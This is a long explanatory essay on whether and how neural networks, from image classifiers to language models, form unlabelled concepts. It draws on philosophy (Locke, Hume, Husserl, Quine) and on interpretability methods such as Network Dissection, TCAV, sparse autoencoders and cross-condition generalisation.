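A network can form classes of objects without scene labels. Such labels might contain more information about objects than they appear to, since people who distinguish hangars from runways already know about airplanes, so Bau and colleagues examined a network trained without labels. It learned to generate pictures of kitchens that resembled a collection of real photographs. One of its middle layers had 19 units specific to whole objects and 41 specific to parts of objects. In a similar network trained on outdoor pictures of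 churches, removing 20 "tree" units eliminated more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

### The next token

A language model learns to continue "The organism that grows roots is the" with words such as "oak" or "tulip", but nothing in its training marks these words as plants. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, explain how the class can form anyway. They start from a table that records which words ever follow which contexts in the training text. Here is a smaller version of their example, with a 1 wherever the word can complete "The organism that … is the":

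| | moves about | eats other organisms | grows roots | has green leaves | stays warm-blooded | lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **trout** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **oak** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **tulip** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is to subtract each column's average from its entries, which turns "moves about" into ½, ½, −½, −½. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a number for its strength. The stronger of this table's two patterns, at about 2.12, contrasts dog and trout with oak and tulip, and the weaker, at 1, contrasts dog with trout. The words "animal" and "plant" are not in the table, but the division between animals and plants is its strongest pattern because the animals share contexts with each other, and so do the plants.

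Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that next-token training arranges a model's activations along such patterns, although the model never constructs the table. They also argue that the model learns stronger patterns sooner, so it would separate animals from plants before dogs from trout. In their mathematics, they assume an idealised model in which training can place the activations for each context anywhere.

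A single pattern may not match a class that people would recognise. In the researchers' example, the second pattern separates mammals from other animals, but it also separates two descriptions of plants, growing roots and reproducing with pollen. Finding the mammals requires combining it with the pattern that separates animals from plants.

### Reward

The board game Go provides evidence about learning from reward. *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, discusses Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and learned its strategy entirely by playing against itself, so its only signal was whether it won. Go has far too many positions to memorise, so to play well, a network has to treat a new position like earlier ones that led to a win, even when the stones are shifted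 or the board is rotated. Human experts describe such similarities with words like "influence" and "stability", but nobody gave the program these labels.

Without look-ahead search, AlphaGo still won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulates more than 100,000 games each turn. AlphaGo's networks had evidently learned to group positions in useful ways, though AlphaGo, unlike its successor, had also trained on human games. This is weaker evidence than the scene network's, because strong play does not show whether any feature corresponds to "influence" or to something else that helps to win.

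### Filters, pooling and depth

AlphaGo and the scene network both use a design called a deep convolutional network. Buckner argues that such networks perform "transformational abstraction", meaning they convert an input step by step into forms that depend less and less on irrelevant details such as position, size and angle.

The process starts with filters, which make the same small calculation at every place in an image. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. If 0 is dark and 1 is light, this filter turns the row of pixels 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light.

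A nonlinear step called rectification then replaces negative numbers with zero. If the row goes from light to dark, as in 1 1 0 0, the filter gives 0 −1 0, which rectification turns into 0 0 0. A second filter that subtracts the right pixel from the left gives 0 1 0 for the same row. A unit in the next layer can add the results of both filters and so respond to an edge in either direction. Without rectification, the two results would always be opposites and cancel out.

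Next, max-pooling passes on only the largest number in a neighbourhood. For the original filter, it gives these results:

| Input | After the filter | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 |

An output of 1 now means that there is an edge somewhere in the row. Pooling has discarded the edge's position.

In a real network each pooling step covers a small area, so it removes only small shifts. The next layer's filters combine the pooled edges into corners, and another pooling step removes small shifts in the corners. This repeats up to whole objects. The counts from the scene network are consistent with this. Its units matched 28 kinds of object two layers before the last convolutional layer and 51 in the last one.

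Training sets the numbers in the filters, but engineers chose to include pooling, which builds in the assumption that exact position rarely matters. Buckner accepts this because the assumption is useful for almost any visual category and contains no knowledge of particular classes, such as airplanes or chairs. He calls a representation more abstract, relative to a task, if it tolerates more of the variation that the task requires it to ignore. Training does not guarantee that the property the representation preserves is the one people had in mind, and a network can rely instead on a cue that usually accompanies it.

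### Locke's triangle

Buckner thinks these networks solve a problem for the British empiricists, who held that our ideas come from experience. We only see particular triangles, so the empiricists had to explain where the general idea of a triangle comes from. John Locke wrote in 1690 that this idea must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed him for describing something contradictory. Berkeley and David Hume proposed that we think about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. But then we must already know which of its properties to ignore and which examples are representative. Hume attributed the choice of ideas to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

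After enough filtering and pooling, the activations for very different triangles lie close together, in a region separate from the one for squares. Buckner suggests that Locke's general idea is a region of this kind. It includes points for equilateral and scalene triangles but is not a picture of a triangle, so the contradiction disappears. Hume's examples would come from running the process in reverse, from a point in the region back to an image. Pooling discards some information, so the reverse process requires something extra, such as a separately trained generator. Networks with such additions have produced plausible images of new chairs from many angles.

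Buckner credits these networks only with "subjective category representations". He does not claim that they have general intelligence, that they could discover logical and mathematical properties unaided, or that they have concepts in Frege's sense, which people can share and which come with objective standards of correctness. Subjective category representations are enough to meet the sorting criterion, but they do not show that a network meets any of the other criteria.

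### Does similarity presuppose a concept?

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, objects that no process of this kind could produce concepts. He draws on the German philosopher Edmund Husserl's argument against the empiricists. A red triangle is similar to a red square in colour and to a green triangle in shape, so grouping things by colour requires something to single out colour as the respect that counts. If that is a similarity among earlier similarities, the same question arises about those, and so on without end. If it is the property of being red, the explanation assumes the general idea it was supposed to explain.

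Lopes also uses an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine that grouping by similarity yields at best "half-entities", because it cannot distinguish meeting the same thing again from meeting another one just like it. Drawing that distinction requires what Quine called the apparatus of identity and quantification, which includes plurals, "same", "every" and "some". In an example Lopes borrows from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a network can recognise photographs of the baseball player Derek Jeter by treating them as a category of similar pictures, without representing that one man appears in all of them.

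A defender of Buckner can answer the regress by pointing to the weights. The edge filter responds to changes in brightness because of its arithmetic, without any prior idea of an edge. Training fixes which similarity counts in the same way. If the target depends on shape, weights that ignore colour produce fewer errors. This explains well how a network comes to sort by shape, but Husserl was asking what a thinker means by a general term. The weights determine how a network responds to every possible picture, but not which of those responses are mistakes. When unit 150 responds to a shiny tube, it is wrong only if its class is airplanes. The objection is therefore more serious for someone who holds the error criterion than for someone who thinks sorting is enough.

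Lopes also describes ways to avoid his conclusion. Researchers could take the success of these networks as evidence that Husserl and Quine demanded too much, or they could admit that they use "concept" loosely. He prefers to combine a network with a language of thought, an inner code of separate symbols with logical structure. The network would learn to recognise cat-like things, and anything close enough to the kind would activate the symbol for a cat.

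He argues for a language of thought by elimination, since he knows of no other way to represent kinds. His argument doesn't rule out a network learning to track individual objects if its task required it, though sorting single photographs does not. The objection doesn't support the language criterion either, because Lopes cites evidence that children meet Quine's conditions before they master a language.

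### From image networks to transformers

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have no built-in pooling of neighbouring positions, so Buckner's account of pooling does not apply to them directly. They use attention, which updates each token's activations with information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on what those tokens are. Transformers might still learn to group inputs by what is relevant to the target and ignore the rest.

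Even this is open to doubt on theoretical grounds. The explanation of the animal and plant example relies on different contexts sharing next words, but a long passage of text rarely occurs twice, so it usually has only one recorded continuation. A theory called neural collapse predicts that training will eventually space the answers equally far apart when every input has a single correct answer and all answers are equally common. The activations for a red circle would then be no closer to those for a red square than to those for a blue star.

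Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this by training small transformers on an artificial language. Each of its 800 inputs consisted of an irrelevant identifying number, a shade and a variety of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct answer was one of eight unrelated labels, in this case "red_circle", and no label stood for red alone. Early in training, the models placed inputs with the same colour or the same shape closer together, even when their labels differed. They could learn this from the data because dark red and light red occur with the same four labels.

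The grouping then faded. In the largest model, with eight layers, it was clear after 30 passes through the data, but by 10,000 passes the activations had moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts. These measurements come from the last layer, and the researchers report that the grouping can remain visible in earlier layers. Transformers can thus form unlabelled classes without pooling, but may later lose those classes if the final answer does not depend on them. It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, which are trained on much more varied text and whose training differs in many other ways.

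Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a more general argument. They assume that hidden variables, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the possible combinations of values of these variables, they prove that under certain conditions a model's activations for a text *x* are approximately

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** [log *p*(*c*₁ | *x*), log *p*(*c*₂ | *x*), …] + **b**

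Here *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) is the probability of the first combination given the text, **A** is a fixed table of weights and **b** is a fixed list of numbers. Apart from this mixing, the activations record how likely each combination is. The conditions include enough data, successful training and text that almost completely reveals the hidden variables. Experiments on several families of language models gave results consistent with the theorem. But the proof assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text, so it cannot show that people would recognise the classes a model forms. It also doesn't guarantee that each variable can be separated from the mixture. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, while a model's activations typically have only thousands of dimensions.

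*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later work, questions whether his empiricism extends to transformers that link text and images. It cites tests of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with captions. CLIP passed more than 92 percent of tests on single descriptions such as "red cube". With new combinations of two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, it was right 31.4 percent of the time, and on new cases of relations such as "cube behind cylinder" it was never right. These scores show that a network can have features for red and for cubes without reliably tracking which object is red. CLIP is an old model, so they do not show what current systems can do.

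## How do researchers tell what a feature stands for and whether the model uses it?

Training doesn't label the features it produces, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for and whether the network uses it or merely contains it. Some methods start from a human category and look for a match inside the network. Others find features first and describe them later, which requires fewer assumptions about the categories a network might have.

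### Matching units to a list of categories

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method that later identified unit 150 as an airplane detector. They compared each unit of an image network with 1,197 visual categories, using pictures in which most of the labels applied to individual pixels. For each unit *k*, they found the level of activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all image positions. *M*ₖ(*x*) is the region of picture *x* where the unit exceeds that level, and *L*꜀(*x*) is the region labelled with category *c*. The score, called intersection over union, is

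IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums are over the pictures. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score was above 0.04. For regions of this size, an overlap of 8 pixels would be enough, since 8/192 is just over 0.04.

Freiesleben objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that this cut-off is far too low, and that even the best examples in the study score only about 0.3. Scores are low partly because the method counts a unit as active at only 0.5 percent of positions, so a perfectly selective unit for a category that fills 10 percent of the pixels could score at most about 0.05. A low score is therefore poor evidence of whether a unit detects a category. Human judgments of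 the pictures gave the method moderate support. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted the program's description for 71 percent of the units that people could interpret, compared with 91 percent for descriptions written by a person. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.

With so many categories, some matches might occur by chance. To check, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which mixes the units together without losing any information. The number of categories with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the original units match human categories much better than arbitrary directions do. Because the rest of the network can undo the rotation and give exactly the same outputs, a network can perform well without units that people can interpret.

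### Testing a category of one's own

Network Dissection can't find a category that is missing from its list. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let researchers define a category with their own examples. To study stripes in a network that recognises zebras, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

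So far this is an ordinary probe. The next step measures whether a small push along *v* would raise the network's score for "zebra". If *h* is that score and *f*(*x*) are the activations for picture *x*, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how much the zebra score changes with each activation. The final result, the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is a fraction of the zebra pictures:

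TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If the push would raise the zebra score for 80 pictures out of 100, the result is 0.8. Because any set of photographs yields some vector, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random photographs and accepted a category only if its results differed consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, although neither red nor stripes was a training label.

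Researchers still use and revise this method. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) covers averaging scores over repeated runs, which *α-TCAV* (2026) still describes as the state of the art. The score has a known weakness in that it counts signs and ignores sizes. It is 0 both when a push along *v* changes nothing in any picture and when the push always counts against the zebra. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors can have different effects in different layers, mix related categories and depend on where something appears in the picture.

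*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a more serious problem. The direction that best separates the examples may not be the one that encodes the class. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the picture's brightness, plus 1 if there are stripes, and the second is the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for striped pictures and 0 for the rest, so the classifier chooses the direction (1, −1). Suppose also that the network's output depends only on the second activation and rises as the picture gets darker. A push along (1, −1) lowers the second activation and so raises the output for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 1, although the output has nothing to do with stripes. Vectors from standard classifiers produced arbitrary scores in experiments with a controlled set of bird images.

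### Finding features first

A sparse autoencoder needs no categories at the start. For activations *x*, it calculates

*z* = σ(*xW*ₑₙ꜀ + *b*ₑₙ꜀) and *x̂* = *zW*_dec + *b*_dec

Here *z* is the list of feature strengths, *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*, the *W*s are tables of weights and the *b*s are fixed offsets. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the original design, training looks for the weights that minimise

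‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The two terms penalize error and total strength, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.1 and a total strength of 5, and another has an error of 0.3 and a total strength of 2. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so training favors the second solution, which is sparser. With λ at 0.01, they are 0.15 and 0.32, so training favors the first, which is more accurate.

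Many newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the strongest features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs, including BatchTopK, which was set to keep 80 or 160 features. Whatever the design, the objective doesn't refer to human categories, so a feature can help rebuild activations without matching anything a person would recognise.

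Researchers can describe a feature by showing a language model the passages that activate it most strongly and asking what the passages have in common. They can then test the description by checking whether it predicts which new passages activate the feature. This method doesn't require a fixed list of categories and has largely become standard for language models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such descriptions are often broad summaries and record only when a feature is active, not what it changes.

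Features for single words offer a rare chance to check automated descriptions, because the right answer is known. Cho and colleagues identified 364 such features in GPT-2 Small. The description included the word itself for 64 percent of them, whereas descriptions of other features included the most activating token in 8 percent of cases. A description might be accurate without the word, but these are the easiest features to describe. This check doesn't test abstraction, meaning whether a description still fits when the wording or language changes.

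### What examples leave open

All these methods connect a feature to a class through a limited number of examples. Räz argues that the examples never settle which class, because many different classes contain them. Freiesleben imagines someone looking for a basketball direction with a collection in which basketballs are the only orange things, and who might find a direction for orange instead. A similar ambiguity arose in the 2017 study, where the program matched one unit to crosswalks and a person described it as responding to horizontal lines.

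A longer list of categories, or letting people write their own descriptions, would partly answer Räz's complaint about fixed lists. But neither would settle whether the feature in the crosswalk example stands for crosswalks or horizontal lines, because a crosswalk's stripes are horizontal lines and both descriptions fit the same part of the picture. Räz connects this difficulty with Quine's argument that what people point at and say never fully determines what their words refer to.

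Freiesleben suggests combining methods that could go wrong in different ways and trusting the results on which they agree. A researcher could compare a concept activation vector with a picture generated to activate the same part of the network as strongly as possible. Agreement means less if the methods rely on the same photographs, because researchers could then confuse orange with basketballs whichever method they used. He also suggests using artificial data with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects, so that researchers can control which properties occur together. In his example, blue basketballs and orange pumpkins would quickly separate orange things from basketballs.

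New examples can rule out any particular rival interpretation of a feature, but never all possible rivals at once. The same problem applies to human language, which was the subject of Quine's argument. If people can have concepts even though observers never fully settle what their words refer to, the same uncertainty can't show that networks have none. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can present as many inputs as needed and measure the response to each.

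### Is every feature a clean unit?

Describing features one at a time assumes that each has a meaning that fits into a short phrase, which is a stronger assumption than the linear representation hypothesis. Even if a network stored everything as directions, some directions might represent intermediate steps in a calculation and match nothing in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times has to keep count, but the inputs on which its counter reached seven would probably look like a random collection.

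It is also unclear what should count as one feature. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, all perpendicular and equally long. A red circle is then the sum of two features, each with strength 1. A sparse autoencoder with enough room could instead learn nine features, one for each combination. The penalty on total strength would favour this, because a single "red circle" feature needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.4, while separate "red" and "circle" features need a total of 2. The researcher would then find nine separate classes in a model that combines six features, so the method could hide the structure that the combination criterion requires.

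Freiesleben gives another reason for caution, which is that good performance evidently doesn't require individual units to specialise in one class. He cites experiments in which networks sometimes became more accurate when researchers discouraged this specialisation during training.

Researchers can reply that their work doesn't depend on every feature being clean. One well-tested feature for airplanes is enough to show that a network has formed that class. But the assumption matters if someone concludes that a model lacks a class because no feature in the dictionary matches it. The model might spread the class over several features, or represent it in a way that the autoencoder doesn't capture.

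### Readable is not the same as used

In the example with two activations, a probe can detect stripes without error, even though the stripes have no effect on the output. The activations may contain information about a class only because it was in the input and no layer removed it, or because it usually accompanies something the network does use.

Freiesleben argues that researchers have been vague about what it means for a network to represent a concept, and he proposes a definition that experiments could refute. Part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

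- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or altering the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

If a feature represents addition, it should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network fail at sums it could previously do. Matching features to examples tests only whether a feature is active when the thing it supposedly represents is present. Researchers can test whether the network uses the feature by changing or removing it, but they need to compare the result with that of a similar change elsewhere, since almost any damage to a network might make its output worse.

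By this standard, Freiesleben finds only weak evidence that single units represent concepts. He reports follow-up experiments in which removing units lowered accuracy on particular classes by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one case. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane", and he expects that removing all of them would do little harm.

But removing one unit should have only a small effect if 36 others do the same job. The scene network's accuracy on ski resorts fell almost to chance without 20 of its units, which shows that a group can matter far more than its members seem to individually. This does not refute his prediction about airplanes, because the researchers chose those 20 units for their effect on accuracy, not for matching a category. His objection also applies less to sparse autoencoders and concept activation vectors, which look for directions across many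 units.

### Removing features from language models

Cho and colleagues tested whether single-word features are causally necessary, meaning that removing them makes the model less likely to produce the word. Whenever such a feature was active in a sample of web text, they subtracted its contribution from the activations and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength from the same autoencoder. They ran the test in 208 layers, counting each pairing of a model with a set of autoencoders separately. In 178 of them, removing the word's own feature lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the comparison feature did.

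Many of the effects were small. Among features for numbers, 58 percent changed a word's logit by more than 0.1, enough to alter its odds by about 10 percent. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the total, but only 13 percent of them had an effect that large. Removing a feature in an early layer mostly disturbed the layers that followed, while removing one in a late layer changed the output more directly.

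Cho and colleagues also tested whether other features back up the feature for a given word. They removed that feature and checked where the word then ranked among the model's candidates, as read from the same layer. With LlamaScope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama-type models, the word stayed within about twice its former rank for 96 to 98 percent of the features, so other features apparently carry much of the same information. With autoencoders for the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62 to 71 percent. The difference might come from the language models or from the autoencoders. Two kinds of autoencoder trained on the same models also gave different results for the same words, so the causal role of a "feature" depends partly on the tool that found it.

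Liu and Deng begin with a feature's weights instead of examples. The encoder weights determine what switches the feature on, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the activations. Multiplying the decoder weights by the matrix that converts activations into logits shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For instance, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten most promoted tokens are similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and if it strongly affects only a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models are semantic by this definition, though the share depends on the thresholds they chose.

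Liu and Deng then removed 100 semantic features per tested layer, each in the passage that activated it most. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a matched non-semantic feature did. The median change in a layer was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. These effects are much larger than those Cho and colleagues found for single-word features, probably partly because Cho and colleagues averaged over all the text in which a feature was active, while Liu and Deng used only the passage where it was most active.

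Other features mainly affected attention. Some influence which tokens a given token attends to, and removing one of these changed the relevant attention more than removing a matched feature did, with a median ratio of at least 43. Others make a token more likely to receive attention from later tokens, and for these the median ratio was between 9 and 37. A description based on the passages that activate such a feature could be accurate and still miss what the feature does.

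### Do the same features come back?

If a feature belongs to the language model, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values for training. Only 30 percent of the features recurred in autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

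Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and compared the results with an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart by its encoder and its decoder weights, and if both pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, which means an angle of less than about 46 degrees. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK design | Design with a penalty on strength |
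|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even the smallest of these autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the individual features are right. The scores for the automated descriptions did not consistently improve with more data, so they don't reveal when features are wrong either.

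Features that fail to recur may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, however, they occupy regions of the activation space that do recur. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map with different arrows, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. In such cases, the region may be a property of the model even though the choice of directions within it comes from the autoencoder.

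### When a feature guides action

A feature should pass four tests before it counts as guiding what a model does:

1. It responds to members of its class that researchers did not use to identify it, and much less to near misses that would fit a rival description.
2. Removing, adding or swapping it changes the output in the way that its class predicts.
3. The change is larger than the effect of altering a comparable feature, and it mostly concerns behaviour related to the class.
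4. The result holds when researchers locate the feature again with a retrained autoencoder or another method, or when they intervene on a region that recurs.

The model may still use a feature that fails the second test when researchers remove it, because other features may take over its role. Removing all of these features together, or strengthening the original one, can reveal this. None of the four tests requires a word for the class. Researchers can define the class by examples alone and use the way the model normally treats those examples to predict how the output should change.

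## How are features ranked by abstraction and generality?

A feature can guide what a network does and still group inputs by spelling or appearance, much as Cerella's pigeons recognised Charlie Brown by his local details. Researchers measure a feature's abstraction by changing the surface form of an input, keeping its content fixed and checking whether the feature's response stays the same. They measure generality by comparing the breadth of the classes that different features pick out. Several published rankings mix abstraction with generality.

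### Training on squares, testing on circles

A precise definition of abstraction comes from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. Once a monkey had seen how the new rules applied to one image, it did better than chance on the others the first time they appeared. It had apparently treated the current set of rules, called the context, as a single thing that applied to every image.

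Finding neurons that carry information about the context would not explain this. With enough neurons, every combination of image and context has its own pattern of activity, even if the patterns are random, so a linear decoder (a probe, in the terms used so far) can separate almost any grouping of them. Bernardi and colleagues therefore trained each decoder on some combinations and tested it on others, which they call cross-condition generalisation. An ordinary test uses new trials of the combinations the decoder was trained on. They averaged the score over every choice of held-out combinations, and counted a variable as abstract if this average differed significantly from the score for randomly placed points.

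Two invented layouts show the difference. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles, and its activations for the four are:

| | Grid layout | Twisted layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Red square** | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| **Blue square** | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.4) |
| **Red circle** | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| **Blue circle** | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0.4) |

A maximum-margin decoder puts its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. With only two examples, the boundary lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them. In the grid layout, a colour decoder trained on the squares classifies a point as blue if its second coordinate is above 0.5. The circles have second coordinates of 0 and 1, so the decoder classifies both correctly.

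In the twisted layout, colour is fully decodable from all four points because the third coordinate is 0 for red things and 0.4 for blue things. But a decoder trained only on the squares relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the squares differ more. It scores each point by adding 0.4 times the third coordinate to the second. The red square scores 0 and the blue square 1.16, so the boundary is at 0.58. The decoder therefore misclassifies the red circle, which scores 1, as blue and the blue circle, which scores 0.16, as red. A decoder trained on the circles gets both squares wrong in the same way. The second coordinate separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, so it doesn't represent colour.

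Real recordings can also give scores below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained on the activity of hippocampal neurons to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When applied to the positions of prey on the same screen, the decoder was right 73 percent of the time for prey the person had chosen but only 32 percent for prey they had not. The paper attributes the low score to an inverted axis and counts it as generalisation because the relation is consistent. Still, any mechanism that reads left and right from one fixed direction would usually get the side of the unchosen prey wrong.

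A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the arrows that run from red to blue. In the grid layout, the arrows for squares and circles point the same way, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. In the twisted layout, the cosine is about −0.72. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies both measures to the activations of language models and compares them with ordinary decoding accuracy. It reports that abstract geometry emerges selectively when the models make inferences. Bernardi and colleagues likewise found that the geometry in monkeys changed with events in the task and with performance. How abstractly a network represents a variable may depend on what the network is doing.

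A network can represent features abstractly without discarding detail the way pooling does in Buckner's account. The grid layout does lose something, since no single linear boundary can separate red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. But if the blue square and the red circle each gain a third coordinate of 0.2, while the other two have 0, a linear boundary can separate the two groups, and a colour decoder trained on the squares still gets both circles right. Bernardi and colleagues found this combination of abstraction and flexibility in three areas of the monkey brain and in simulated networks.

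Cross-condition generalisation measures abstraction only across the conditions that researchers vary. A direction for colour might be the same for squares and circles but different for photographs and drawings. The score also does not measure how broad a class the direction represents, since a direction for one shade of red could transfer between shapes just as well as a direction for all warm colours.

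### Descriptions in a formal language

A cross-condition test needs someone to choose the variable first. Researchers usually rely on automated descriptions to compare thousands of features whose classes nobody chose, but descriptions in ordinary language are worded too inconsistently to compare easily. For example, one method described two features that both respond to "Advertisement" as "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

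Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a small formal language, named after the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

- A **symbol** matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A **lexeme** matches the forms of one word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A **field** matches words from a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

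Elements can appear in sequence, so a feature that responds to a politician's surname after a title is described as the field "political title" followed by the field "last name". A context limits a match to one subject, such as politics, so that the colour word counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple".

The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote an expression for each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. On standard tests, the expressions predicted what activates a feature about as well as ordinary descriptions did. They were also more consistent, though they still usually changed when GPT-4o-mini saw a different sample of passages for the same feature. The expressions were identical across samples 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0 percent for two methods that use ordinary English.

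Boggust and colleagues then described 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In later layers, the expressions had more elements on average, with more fields and fewer lexemes. They conclude that features become more complex and more abstract with depth.

This measure mixes abstraction with generality. Going from a symbol to a lexeme increases abstraction, because the feature still responds when the word's ending changes. Going from a lexeme to a field also widens the class, because there are many more colours than forms of the word "red". Adding a context lengthens the expression but narrows the class. A rise in the number of elements could therefore mean that features are more abstract, or only that they respond under more specific conditions. None of the elements shows whether a feature for "red" also responds to the French "rouge".

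The expressions can also describe the wrong class because they are too brief. One feature responds to the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but its expression was the field "musician", which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it.

### A census of features

Another approach is to give each feature a grade. In the census in *Beyond Token Scale*, a language model judged 1,000 randomly chosen features from each dictionary. For each feature, it saw ten passages from different documents that strongly activated the feature, and it gave one of three grades:

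| Grade | Meaning | Passages it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reusable rule | no rule covers 6 of 10 |
| 1 | a surface rule alone, such as an exact word or a punctuation pattern | at least 8 of 10 |
| 2 | a semantic or functional concept is the best explanation | at least 6 of 10 |

A feature passed if it received grade 2 and no surface rule was enough to explain its passages. The researchers applied this test to autoencoders trained on one layer of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-9B. With a standard autoencoder, which encodes one token at a time, 17.2 percent of features passed. With an autoencoder that encoded the average activations of whole passages of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8 percent passed. Both autoencoders used the same language model, layer, training text and dictionary size. Averaging probably helps because any single word contributes little to the average of a long passage.

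The census measures abstraction only roughly, because its rubric counts names as surface patterns and the judge sees only passages that activate the feature, not similar ones that don't. A more direct test used features for kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, or changing a plan after hitting an obstacle. The word "wait" often accompanies backtracking, but a sign can ask visitors to wait by the entrance without any backtracking, and a driver can turn back from a blocked road without saying "wait".

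For each autoencoder, the researchers chose the feature that best identified backtracking and tested it on 100 new passages. They had a language model rewrite each passage twice, once keeping the reasoning without the usual cue words and once keeping cue words without the reasoning. In the versions without cue words, the passage-level feature detected 66 percent of the backtracking, while the features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5 percent.

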